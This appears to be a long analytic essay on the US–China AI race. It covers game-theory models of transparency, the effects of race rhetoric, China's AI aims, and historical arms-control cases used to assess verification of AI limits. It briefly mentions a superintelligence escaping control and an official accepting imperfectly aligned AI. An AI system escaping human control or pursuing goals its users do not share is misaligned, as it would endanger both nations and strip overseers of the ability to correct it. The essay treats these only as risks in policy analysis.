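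Transparency doesn't always help, though. In an earlier model by the same economists, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can stop permanently but learn only after a delay that their rival has stopped. If the delay is too long, neither may ever stop, and disaster is then certain. But if the firms also suspect each other of being fanatics who will never stop, a somewhat shorter delay can make things worse. Each firm then prefers to keep racing until it has proof that the other has stopped, and if both wait for proof, neither stops.

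In one numerical example, each firm thinks there is only about an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational. If the unit of time is a year, the firms could still agree to stop at the same moment when news takes more than about 28 months to arrive on average. With a delay of between 7 and 28 months, they always race to disaster. With a shorter delay, stopping works again, because a firm that stops first can expect a rational rival to follow soon. This result depends on many assumptions, but it suggests that slightly better monitoring may not be enough when trust is very low.

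*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause between the United States and China. It finds that deterring a secret advance requires more monitoring when there is less time to respond to it. If AI progress speeds up, a level of transparency that was once enough may therefore become inadequate.

### Whether secrecy makes the race safer

Information about rivals makes the race more dangerous in the first model, while transparency mostly makes it safer in the later ones, because competitors can use the information differently. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team can use what it knows about a rival only to decide how much to skimp on safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's, it can also respond if the rival speeds up, and the threat of a response gives both a reason to hold back.

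The difference is clearest if two competitors are level and both know it. In the first model the gap is zero, so the leader's safety is zero and disaster is certain. In the second, the two can advance together at the safety threshold and run no risk. The same difference appears in the invented numbers above. If the risk is between 10 and 20 percent a year and the firms must choose a speed once, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. A firm that races against a pacing rival increases its profits by 30 percent a year instead of 10, and the extra 20 points are worth the risk. If the rival can respond immediately, that advantage disappears and pacing becomes possible.

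Which model fits better depends on how quickly the race moves. Over several years, the United States and China can watch each other, slow down a little and see whether the other does the same. During the last weeks of an intelligence explosion, each might have to make a single decision before the other could respond, and learning that the other was close behind could then be dangerous.

The two governments already know from public rankings that the race is close, but neither knows how good the other's unreleased models are. This kind of secrecy makes pacing harder, so more openness about internal progress would probably make the race safer, at least while both sides still have time to respond. Openness might not make it safer if, for example, a state learned that its rival's hidden system was much closer to its own than it had thought.

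A state could reveal how capable its systems are, and how fast it is developing new ones, without revealing how it builds them. Sharing the methods would have a different effect. In Gan's model, three racing laboratories get through the most dangerous period of AI development in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common limit on research would stretch the period to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4 percent. The laboratories would slow to the same pace without a limit if they all published each finding immediately, because none could get ahead by hurrying.

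This differs from the first model, in which perfectly equal teams are in the greatest danger, because those teams can still win by skipping precautions, whereas Gan's laboratories immediately give away anything they gain by rushing. The figures come from an illustrative scenario and are not estimates. Gan also acknowledges that real companies publish late, keep some research private and worry about foreign rivals. The United States and China are both unlikely to publish every discovery immediately, and if only one did, the other could build on its findings in secret.

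All these models leave out much that governments would consider. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that states in their model cannot spy or choose what to disclose, although spying probably helped the Soviet Union build the bomb a year or two sooner. States cannot fake their results in any of the models. The models also leave out Stafford and Trager's knowledge-sharing bargain and, like the two-by-two games, treat each competitor as a single decision-maker.

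Competitors also cannot attack each other in any of these models. In reality, a state could hide its progress for fear of a preventive attack, even if it had no intention of cheating. The models that support openness leave out that risk.

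## Whether calling AI a race makes states race

The models so far take each side's payoffs and beliefs as given. But what politicians and executives say can change both, and some critics think talk of an AI race has helped create one. In their account, leaders begin to see AI as a race they must win and adopt policies to win it. The rival responds to those policies by speeding up, which seems to prove the leaders right.

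Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, has made versions of this argument for years. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warned that talk of a race and an actual race both carry risks, such as corner-cutting on safety and a greater chance of conflict. They accepted that the talk partly reflected real changes, including the ambitious AI goals China had announced. Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), concluding that the story of China racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall and colleagues).

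*When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three colleagues, studies how technology companies used this story. One of the four summarises the research in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in Transformer. In 2017 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars in public money to help OpenAI compete. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would leave the United States behind China. When the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI plans in 2025, OpenAI's response mentioned China more than 30 times, including in its case for looser copyright rules.

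These companies wanted contracts and lighter regulation, which is a reason to check their claims but doesn't make the claims false. Transformer acknowledges that some of the people making these claims have legitimate concerns.

### Race talk in Washington

Both American parties describe AI as a race. In 2024, a congressional commission proposed a Manhattan Project-like programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note. In his farewell address in January 2025, President Biden warned that AI could create new threats but said that America, not China, must lead its development. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites this speech and a Senate hearing that May, where the Republican Ted Cruz wanted to "beat China in the AI race" and the Democrat Maria Cantwell wanted to "win against China".

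The Trump administration made the idea official policy in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, which opens by declaring that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, also quote Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, who said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Hegseth was willing to accept AI that did not fully share its users' goals rather than fall behind.

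President Trump often repeated the message in 2026. In July he told CNBC that "whoever's number one is going to really win the race", according to Prokerala's *Trump says US must win AI race* (2026). ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reported that in September, the day after Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower development, Trump played down the need for government checks because he did not want to lose the American lead. Rendall and colleagues quote his slogan from the same period, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Later that month, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik, he said that AI would have only winners and losers. This expresses the zero-sum view plainly, though by then his government had also agreed with China to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents.

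### From words to policy, and from policy to China's response

Showing that race talk changed American policy is harder than showing that officials used it, but some of the evidence is quite direct. Senior Biden officials told Axios that they had calculated every move on AI to keep China from getting there first, and their administration restricted China's access to advanced chips. When Trump revoked Biden's order on AI safety, his adviser David Sacks defended the decision by arguing that the order had held back American companies with no regard for whether China would hold back its own.

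But politicians have used the same talk to defend opposite policies on selling chips to China. Biden's officials wanted to win by keeping advanced chips out of China. Sacks wants to win by getting the world to use American technology, and has argued that Chinese AI systems should run on American chips too. The Trump administration also dislikes regulation in many other industries, so it might have removed the AI rules anyway. And race talk does not always work. Advertisements for a ten-year ban on state AI laws warned against letting China get the upper hand, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the ban.

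*The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) describes a cycle in which governments use claims about a race to justify spending and restrictions, then treat the results as proof of the race. The paper's best example is the H800, a chip with reduced performance that Nvidia designed to sell in China under American export controls. The Chinese company DeepSeek used H800s to train R1, a model that impressed people around the world in January 2025. Both sides saw R1 as a reason to continue. A committee of the US House of Representatives took it as a sign that the controls had gaps and asked whether China was also getting banned chips through Singapore, while Chinese state media said it showed that the blockade had failed and that sanctions only push Chinese companies to innovate.

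In July 2026, after the United States barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos, Chinese officials also discussed restricting foreign access to China's own best models. The ban seems to have mattered much more than the language around it. Chinese officials would probably have worried just as much if the United States had imposed the same ban without mentioning a race.

Words may still affect Beijing by shaping its view of American intentions. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant said the plan's first line made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one remark, but it suggests how American race talk could weaken the people in Beijing most inclined to slow down.

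Policies meant to win a race can also slow the rival. The chip controls have probably increased China's wish to catch up while reducing its ability to do so, and it is unclear which effect has been larger.

### The Wall Street Game and the Community Game

*The Name of the Game* (Liberman, Samuels and Ross, 2004) found that a game's name can strongly affect whether people cooperate. Stanford students played seven rounds of a prisoner's dilemma for small sums of money. The rules and payoffs were the same for everyone, but the experimenters called it the "Wall Street Game" for some pairs and the "Community Game" for others. In the first round, about one third of the players cooperated in the Wall Street Game and about two thirds in the Community Game, and a large difference persisted in later rounds. The students' dormitory advisers had named those they thought most and least likely to cooperate,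 but their choices did not predict who did. The name had a similar effect among Israeli trainee pilots.

Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2012), in *Social Framing Effects*, reproduced the result with a Community Game and a "Stock Market Game". The name affected how many people cooperated when both players chose at the same time, but not when one player moved after the other or when only one player had a choice to make. If the word "community" simply made people kinder, it should have had an effect in those versions too. The researchers concluded that the name mainly changes what players expect of each other.

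In a stag hunt, a state's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. In the earlier example where each state loses 40 in a disaster, a state should hold back only if it is more than 62.5 percent sure that its rival will. Suppose it is 70 percent sure, but then the rival's president gives a speech about winning the race, and the state becomes only 60 percent sure. It should now race, even though the technology hasn't changed. In a prisoner's dilemma between two purely self-interested states, the speech would make no difference, because both would already be racing.

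People may also tend to see contests as zero-sum without any encouragement. In *Win-Win Denial* (2022), Johnson, Zhang and Keil found that people often deny that both the buyer and the seller benefit from an ordinary purchase, even though both agreed to it. People who think this way will probably find it easy to believe that China's progress in AI harms the United States.

How far students resemble governments is debatable. Governments have intelligence agencies, long debates and much more at stake, so a single word should matter less to them. Both students also heard the same name for the game from a neutral experimenter, whereas Washington and Beijing choose their own words. Groups also tend to compete more than individuals in games like this, which may leave less cooperation for a friendly label to encourage. However, Kertzer (2022), in *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior*,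 compared the same experiments on political elites and ordinary people and found that the two groups usually responded in similar ways. The framing experiments make it plausible that race talk affects governments, but they don't measure how much.

### The missile gap

The missile gap of the late 1950s is a useful historical test because the story was false. After Sputnik, many Americans came to believe, as the Air Force did, that the Soviet Union was far ahead in missiles, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. President Eisenhower doubted that it existed, partly because American spy planes had found little sign of it, but he could not explain why without revealing the secret flights.

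In February 1961 Kennedy's new defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there was no missile gap. The next month Kennedy still asked Congress for money to speed up the Polaris submarine missile and expand production capacity for the land-based Minuteman. By that autumn, satellite photographs had shown that the United States was well ahead, but it went on to deploy 1,000 Minutemen. In *The Best and the Brightest*, the journalist David Halberstam writes that McNamara admitted to Kennedy that 450 would do as well as the 950 he was requesting, but said 950 was the smallest number he could safely take to Congress.

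The Soviet Union responded, though not at once. In October 1961 the Americans publicly announced that they were ahead. A year later Nikita Khrushchev was secretly putting medium-range missiles in Cuba. Many historians think he did this partly to make up for his shortage of long-range ones. After he had to withdraw the missiles from Cuba, the Soviet Union quickly expanded its long-range force, to more than 1,000 missiles by the end of the decade.

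The missile gap therefore followed the pattern that critics of AI race talk describe, but race talk was not the only cause of the build-up. The Soviet Union had in fact launched Sputnik, and Eisenhower had already begun both American missile programmes. Khrushchev's boasts also helped create the false belief. The history is better evidence that a false story can enlarge an arms build-up than that it can start one. It also suggests that correcting the story may come too late, since the Americans kept building after they knew the truth.

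### What China is trying to build

American talk of a race to superintelligence is largely accurate if China is already racing, but it could start a race if China isn't.

China's published plans are the best evidence that China isn't racing to build superintelligence. The AI+ Initiative, its main national strategy for AI, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through industry, boost the economy and cope with an ageing population. China's five-year plan of March 2026 mentions general AI only to say that the country will explore "development paths" for it. China's top economic planning body compares AI to the steam engine and electricity, which benefit a country more through wide use than through being first. China has also not gathered its scarce chips into one national project, as Transformer notes, which a serious state attempt at AGI would probably require.

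Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argue in The Wire China that the race to AGI is really among American companies, and that most of Beijing's influential advisers doubt AGI is close. Rapley's *America and China are stuck in different AI races* (2026) compares the American effort to a series of sprints and the Chinese one to a marathon.

On the other side of the argument, the heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai) have all said that they want to build AGI, and in 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called superintelligence the ultimate goal. By July 2026 a Chinese model ranked among the top three in the world. The government's first national AI plan, published in 2017 before most American race talk, aimed for China to lead in AI by 2030. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) also cites a 1 trillion yuan investment announcement by the state-owned Bank of China and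 reports that Beijing told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. That instruction suggests the government may see AI as more than a technology like electricity.

Published plans are also weak evidence about secret ones. The United States did not announce the original Manhattan Project. China's focus on wide deployment may reflect its shortage of chips as much as its preferences. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says it would make little sense for Chinese laboratories to bet everything on computing power they don't have. If they had as many chips as American laboratories, they might make the same bet.

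On balance, Chinese companies seem to be racing to match the best American AI models, while the Chinese state supports them mainly for economic growth and independence from American technology. There is no good public evidence of a crash programme to build superintelligence. But Beijing could change its policy quickly, and it already has much of what such a programme would need apart from the chips. A country only trying to keep up can also end up a few months behind the leader, where models of the race predict the most danger if enmity is high.

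### The reply that the race is real

People who call AI a race can answer that they are only describing what anyone can see. American and Chinese companies are competing hard, their models are months apart, and both governments restrict what the other side can get. On this view, China would react to American data centres and chip controls whatever Americans called them, and a president who stopped talking about a race would only be less honest. In a stag hunt, a state whose rival is already racing does best to race too, so warning people about the rival could be sensible.

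Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, takes this reply seriously, since the people involved say they are racing and are plainly moving fast. But she objects that they may have no good reason to race. She compares them to chess champions who are playing aggressively although nobody has organised a tournament. Even if two states are racing, speed may not serve their own interests. In the earlier example where each state loses 60 in a disaster, for instance, a state does better to hold back even if its rival races.

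Arbel and Tokson argue that "race" is a poor description because AI has no finish line. The space race ended when someone reached the Moon, but a country that leads in AI this year has to stay ahead next year. Its progress may even help its rivals. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that gave better answers by reasoning longer before replying. OpenAI revealed little about how it worked, but competitors now knew the approach was worth pursuing, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Arbel and Tokson concede that countries have kept leads in stealth aircraft and chip-making machines for decades, but those leads depend on factories and practical experience that rivals can't easily copy.

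Their argument is weakest for superintelligence. In an intelligence explosion, the leading country might get so far ahead that it had effectively crossed a finish line. Arbel and Tokson doubt this because they expect diminishing returns and shortages of electricity and hardware. They may be right, but a government that expects such a lead is making a different forecast, not just being confused by a metaphor.

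So the competition is real, and some American policies would have provoked China even if no one had called AI a race. Race talk probably makes matters somewhat worse by making regulation look like surrender and by convincing Chinese officials that the United States wants to dominate them. Better language alone is unlikely to stop the competition, particularly among American companies.

### When fear of disaster makes a state race harder

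Many critics of race talk want governments to see the race as negative-sum, with the United States and China both likely to lose. That view could encourage restraint, but it could also weaken it. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that because superintelligence is dangerous, the United States needs a lead large enough that it can give up part of it to work on safety. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* argues that Washington and Beijing are already in what Tan calls the "suicide region", where fear of coming second outweighs fear of disaster.

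The result depends on whose project a government thinks is dangerous. Take the earlier payoffs of 10 for victory, −10 for defeat and −20 for disaster. Suppose a state is sure that its rival will race, and thinks the rival's system would have a 40 percent chance of causing a disaster but its own only 10 percent. If it holds back, it expects

0.4 × (−20) + 0.6 × (−10) = −14.

If it races, it has an even chance of finishing first, and the danger depends on who does. Finishing first is worth 0.1 × (−20) + 0.9 × 10 = 7, so it expects

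0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × (−14) = −3.5.

Racing is better by 10.5 points. If a disaster takes away 60 points instead of 20, the state expects −30 from holding back and −13.5 from racing, so racing is better by 16.5. Fear of a worse disaster therefore makes the state want to race more. In the earlier tables, a worse disaster made states hold back because each racer added the same amount of danger. Here the state thinks it is making the world safer by building superintelligence before someone reckless does. If both governments think this way, both race, and at least one of them is wrong about which project is safer.

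A state that is too far behind to win might consider an attack instead. Suppose it values an attack on the rival's data centres, including the likely retaliation, at −12. Waiting is worth −14 if the rival is reckless, but −11 if the state thinks the rival's system has only a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, so it would attack the reckless rival but not the careful one. According to IAPS, an American superintelligence that escaped control would be no better for China than one that gave the United States dominance, so evidence that American laboratories were careless would not reassure Beijing.

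Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over seemingly harmless computer research. But they point out that states have fought preventive wars when they feared a rival would gain a decisive advantage, and that the United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba.

Warnings about AI are therefore more likely to produce restraint if they convince a government that its own laboratories could lose control, and that its rival would slow down too. The Chinese government does not yet seem convinced. Rapley reports that Chinese authorities take many dangers of AI seriously, in some respects more so than Washington. But they regard a runaway superintelligence as mainly an American problem, since American companies are closest to building one. They think the Americans can slow down if they are worried, but China intends to keep going.

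## Why rivalry makes agreements on control hard to reach

Even if the American and Chinese governments both came to fear losing control of AI, they might not reach an agreement on control. Such an agreement is an understanding between states to keep AI under human control through limits, shared rules or exchanges of safety knowledge. Rivals often arm without limits even when an agreement would leave both better off. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, note that the world spent about 2.2 percent of its output on armed forces in 2016, although states could in principle have negotiated a similar balance of power for less.

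### The security dilemma

A state can threaten others without meaning to. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the example of the British navy. Britain needed a fleet large enough to protect its shipping, but a fleet that large could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade.

Jervis thinks the fear of being exploited most strongly drives the security dilemma. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does, but a more vulnerable state has to act on its suspicions. When Americans debated whether to rush the hydrogen bomb, opponents of rushing thought the United States would be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead. Supporters replied that if the Soviets built it first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". Americans who expect superintelligence to bring a decisive strategic advantage now make much the same argument about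 China building it first.

According to Jervis, the strength of the dilemma depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether a state's defensive preparations look different from offensive ones.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Preparations look alike | Even peaceful states arm heavily and may strike first | States threaten each other somewhat, but can be fairly secure |
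| Preparations look different | Aggression is possible, but gives warning | Peaceful states have little to fear |

Leaders' beliefs about these variables can matter more than the truth. Before 1914, European governments thought attack had the advantage, so they rushed to mobilise first, but trenches and machine guns turned out to favour defence.

Analysts disagree about whether AI favours attack or defence. Rendall and colleagues cite warnings that it could help attackers invent new biological weapons, while James Fearon expects nuclear deterrence to survive. Jervis treats secure nuclear forces as equivalent to an advantage for defence, because nobody gains by attacking a country that can destroy them in return. If Fearon is right, the United States and China are safer than they may feel. But if their governments believe that superintelligence will defeat deterrence, they may behave like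 the governments of 1914, which believed that attackers had the advantage.

AI does worse on the second variable, because a model that finds software flaws can help a state repair its own networks or break into its rival's. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, expect military AI to look like civilian AI, with any sign of its purpose hidden in the code. Some preparations are more clearly defensive, such as repairing software or stockpiling vaccines. Rendall and colleagues report that several writers want to steer AI towards uses that favour defenders. This would probably help, but even fortifications can free a state to be aggressive elsewhere. Jervis cites Churchill's account of a German foreign minister who expected in 1936 that new German forts facing France would make the countries of Central Europe rethink their foreign policies.

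Governments can also overlook the option of mutual restraint. Jervis found a British army memo from 1903 about whether to build a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author compared what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, and recommended building. The author never mentioned the possibility that neither would build.

### Inspections that reveal too much

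Coe and Vaynman think rivals fail to reach agreements partly because they fear what inspections would reveal, not only because they fear secret cheating. A state can prove that it is complying by letting inspectors in, but the inspectors may also learn things that their government could use in a war or an arms race. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off.

A simplified version of their model, with invented numbers, shows how it can prevent a deal. Suppose a state can cheat at a cost of 1 a year, with a 10 percent chance each year of completing a forbidden system. Success would leave it 60 points better off than having no deal, so cheating gains it 0.1 × 60 − 1 = 5 on average. If it succeeds or inspectors catch it, it loses the benefits of the deal, which are worth 10. If inspectors have a probability t of catching an unfinished effort, the expected loss is

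10 × (0.1 + 0.9t),

which reaches 5 when t is about 44 percent. Inspections must be at least this good to deter cheating.

Suppose that inspections that caught more than 60 percent of cheating would reveal so much that the inspecting state would rather break the deal and exploit what it had learned. Both sides could then accept any detection rate between 44 and 60 percent. But if the cheat's chance of success rises to 15 percent a year, inspections have to catch about 76 percent, and no rate is both strict enough for one side and safe enough for the other. Coe and Vaynman's model implies that a deal would always be possible if inspections revealed nothing except cheating, however tempting it was to cheat.

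Iraq in the 1990s is one example. Saddam Hussein had suspended his weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, whose work could also have exposed how he was protected. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them, and the office that had concealed the weapons also ran his personal security. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams. American officials took his resistance as evidence that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

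States sometimes oppose inspections to hide a weakness. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of armies and air forces partly because they would have shown how few munitions it had. The minister responsible for the navy spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". A country whose AI was further behind than its rivals thought might refuse inspectors for the same reason.

Inspectors in an AI data centre might learn how a company trains its models, what the armed forces use them for, or how to sabotage the building's power and cooling. They might also find security weaknesses that would help a spy steal the models' weights. A government that was obeying the rules could therefore have good reasons to keep inspectors out, and its rival would have trouble telling whether it was hiding a violation.

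### A state that expects to grow stronger

An agreement that suits both sides today may not suit them next year. So the commitment problem that makes it hard to believe a winner's promise to share can also undermine an agreement to prevent anyone from winning. Jervis points out that even if today's leaders sincerely support an arrangement, their successors may not.

In the earlier example, each state expects −6 from a mutual race and gets 4 from mutual restraint. Suppose they agree to hold back, but after a year of permitted research one of them has a 90 percent chance of winning a race and has cut the risk of disaster to 10 percent. If it broke the agreement and both raced, it would expect

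0.1 × (−20) + 0.9 × (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10) = 5.2,

which is more than it gets from restraint. Its rival would expect −9.2. If the rival had foreseen this, it might have preferred to race at once and expect −6, although both states would have been better off with an agreement that lasted.

Inspections create a commitment problem of their own, because the inspecting state cannot credibly promise never to use what it learns. Rendall and colleagues suggest that AGI might one day help countries make binding commitments. But rivals would first have to trust the AGI that enforced those commitments, and they would probably need an agreement on control before they could safely build it.

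Changes of leadership can also make agreements easier to reach. In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), summarised by New Books Network, Jane Vaynman argues that uncertainty from political change inside a country can make arms control possible. Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985 fits this argument, since the Soviet Union accepted inspections under him that it had refused for decades.

Even asking for talks can weaken a government's bargaining position. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* describes how governments fear that if they look eager for arms control, their rivals will demand concessions in other disputes. An American president who badly wanted an AI agreement might expect China to ask for looser export controls on chips or concessions over Taiwan.

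### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946 the United Nations set up a commission to bring atomic energy under international control. To prepare the American position, a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, consulted a panel led by David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer did much to shape the panel's report, which the government published in March.

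The consultants doubted that inspectors could police national nuclear programmes, because much of the equipment could be used to produce either power or bombs. They proposed that an international authority control the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant, leaving countries only safer work, such as medical research. Any unauthorised enrichment plant would then break the rules, so inspectors would not have to judge its owner's intentions. The authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that no country could gain a large advantage by seizing the plants on its territory.

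President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan. Baruch added swift punishment for violators, which no country could block with its veto in the UN Security Council. He announced the plan on 14 June, with a timetable that favoured the United States. The authority would first have to establish working controls, including a survey of the world's uranium. The United States would then stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over the rest of its knowledge.

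Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks within three months, and would work out the controls separately. He also insisted on keeping the veto. Soviet officials objected that the authority would interfere in their economy and that America's friends would have a majority on it. At the end of December the UN commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but without Soviet consent the plan was never carried out. The limited inspections the Soviet Union offered in 1947 fell well short of what the Americans wanted.

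Each side's timetable would have left the other exposed. Under Baruch's, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to a survey while the United States still had bombs. American planners knew little about where Soviet industry was, so the survey could have helped them choose targets. If Congress or a new president had later abandoned the plan, the Soviet Union could not have taken that information back. Under Gromyko's timetable, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before it could tell whether the Soviet Union was building any. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build one, and that work was under way.

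Historians disagree about whether any plan for international control of the bomb could have worked. Some blame Baruch for adding terms that Moscow was almost certain to refuse, and suspect that many American officials preferred to keep their monopoly. Others think Stalin wanted his own bomb whatever the Americans offered. Barton Bernstein concluded in 1974 that neither government was prepared to take the risks the other required. Stalin's haste to build a bomb makes a comprehensive deal seem very unlikely, though a less demanding American offer might have shown whether he would accept a more limited one.

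Neither the United States nor China has superintelligence yet, so they could take the same steps at the same time, and neither would have to disarm first. The negotiators of 1946 lacked this advantage, and it would disappear if either country built superintelligence.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It has no inspections. During the Cold War, a country that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

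The Soviet Union helped sponsor the treaty and then greatly expanded its own weapons programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories whose official purpose was to make civilian medicines and vaccines. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked on the programme, which developed anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too.

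In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found the story plausible. The West learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

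Biological weapons were hard to control by treaty because a fermenter that makes vaccines can also grow anthrax, and a laboratory can be hidden in an ordinary building. Vaynman and Volpe studied 24 military technologies and put modern biotechnology in a "dead zone" with four others, including cyber weapons and drones. Military and civilian uses of these technologies look alike, and the technologies are so widespread that inspections would expose many unrelated secrets. The Biological Weapons Convention is the only arms control agreement Vaynman and Volpe found in this zone, and they consider it flawed.

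Countries later tried to add inspections and spent years drafting the rules. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss real cheating while exposing American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. This closely resembles the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe.

Sceptics of arms control also doubt that governments punish the cheating they discover. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that Washington usually hesitates to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. American officials raised their suspicions about Sverdlovsk in 1980, but the United States stayed in the treaty.

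The United States could stay in the Biological Weapons Convention without leaving itself defenceless against the secret Soviet weapons programme. President Nixon had given up American biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed, partly because the United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The Soviet programme was dangerous, but it did not let the Soviet Union dominate the United States. If a state secretly built superintelligence under a similar treaty, its rival might have no comparable deterrent.

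### How rivals limited their arms in the Cold War

The United States and the Soviet Union still signed several important arms control agreements while they were enemies. In August 1963, ten months after the Cuban missile crisis, they and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. In May 1972, while American forces were bombing the Soviet ally North Vietnam, Nixon went to Moscow and signed limits on long-range missiles and missile defences. A 1987 treaty eliminated a class of nuclear missiles. According to War on the Rocks, arms control is possible when relations are tense as well as when they are good.

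Rivalry doesn't rule out agreements, but it seems to restrict them to things that each side can check safely. The 1963 nuclear test ban treaty didn't cover underground tests. Other countries could detect explosions in the atmosphere from far away, but underground tests were easier to confuse with earthquakes. The United States wanted at least seven inspections a year to investigate suspicious tremors, and the Soviet Union offered no more than three.

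Soviet objections to inspections had blocked several arms control agreements before the early 1970s. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI (2025)* describes how the agreements reached then relied instead on "national technical means", such as satellites, seismographs and spying. Similar talks on a missile freeze had failed in the 1960s. Coe and Vaynman attribute the later success to better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe give more credit to changes in the missiles, which by then sat in underground silos and no longer looked like space rockets. Both changes probably helped, since satellite photographs are less useful if analysts can't tell missiles from space rockets.

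Rough equality also made agreement easier. By 1972 the Soviet Union had caught up in long-range missiles, so neither side had to accept permanent inferiority. Nor did the two governments need the same motives to agree. According to *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), states negotiate to disarm, to make war less likely or to gain an advantage, and Nixon's government pursued all three aims in the treaty on missile defences.

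When satellites weren't enough, negotiators sometimes found less revealing kinds of inspection. The missiles in the 1987 treaty were small and mobile, so the Americans first demanded inspections at any time and place, but later realised they could not accept the same inspections at their own secret factories. The two sides settled on more limited visits, and the Americans devised a sensor that could detect banned missiles leaving a Soviet factory without revealing the design of permitted ones.

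The United States and the Soviet Union failed to limit anti-satellite weapons in three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and the Soviet Union wanted to count the American space shuttle as a weapon. The Americans worried that inspections would expose their most sensitive satellites. The two countries were signing missile treaties during the same period, so hostility alone cannot explain the failure.

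### Which conditions AI meets

The table compares the missiles that the United States and the Soviet Union limited in 1972 with frontier AI in late 2026.

| Condition | Long-range missiles | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Rough equality | Yes | In models, but not in computing power |
| Visible from outside | Yes | Large data centres are, but their work isn't |
| Countable | Yes | Chips are, but capabilities aren't |
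| Distinct from civilian technology | Mostly | No |
| Time to respond to cheating | Probably years | Perhaps only months |

Equality may help less with AI than it did with missiles. In 1972 neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could disarm the other by building a few dozen extra missiles, so a small lead mattered little. But in the model by Roussel and colleagues, states are most tempted to race when they are nearly level. Equality could therefore make the United States and China more willing to negotiate but also more tempted to cheat.

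Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the same dead zone for arms control as cyber weapons, and think attempts to limit military AI will fail. States could instead agree on how they use AI, for example by promising not to attack each other's power grids with it. But a rival would discover a violation only after the damage, which would be too late if the damage was a loss of control over AI.

Their pessimism applies less to rules that treat military and civilian AI alike. If an agreement limited all very large training runs, inspectors would need to know how much computing a data centre did, but not what it was for. The consultants of 1946 similarly proposed putting all dangerous nuclear work under one authority. Coe and Vaynman suggest that the powers of the 1930s could have made limits on armies easier to check by banning all motor vehicles, but the cost to their economies might have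 been too high. A limit on all large training runs would be much less drastic, though it could still delay valuable medicines and other civilian uses.

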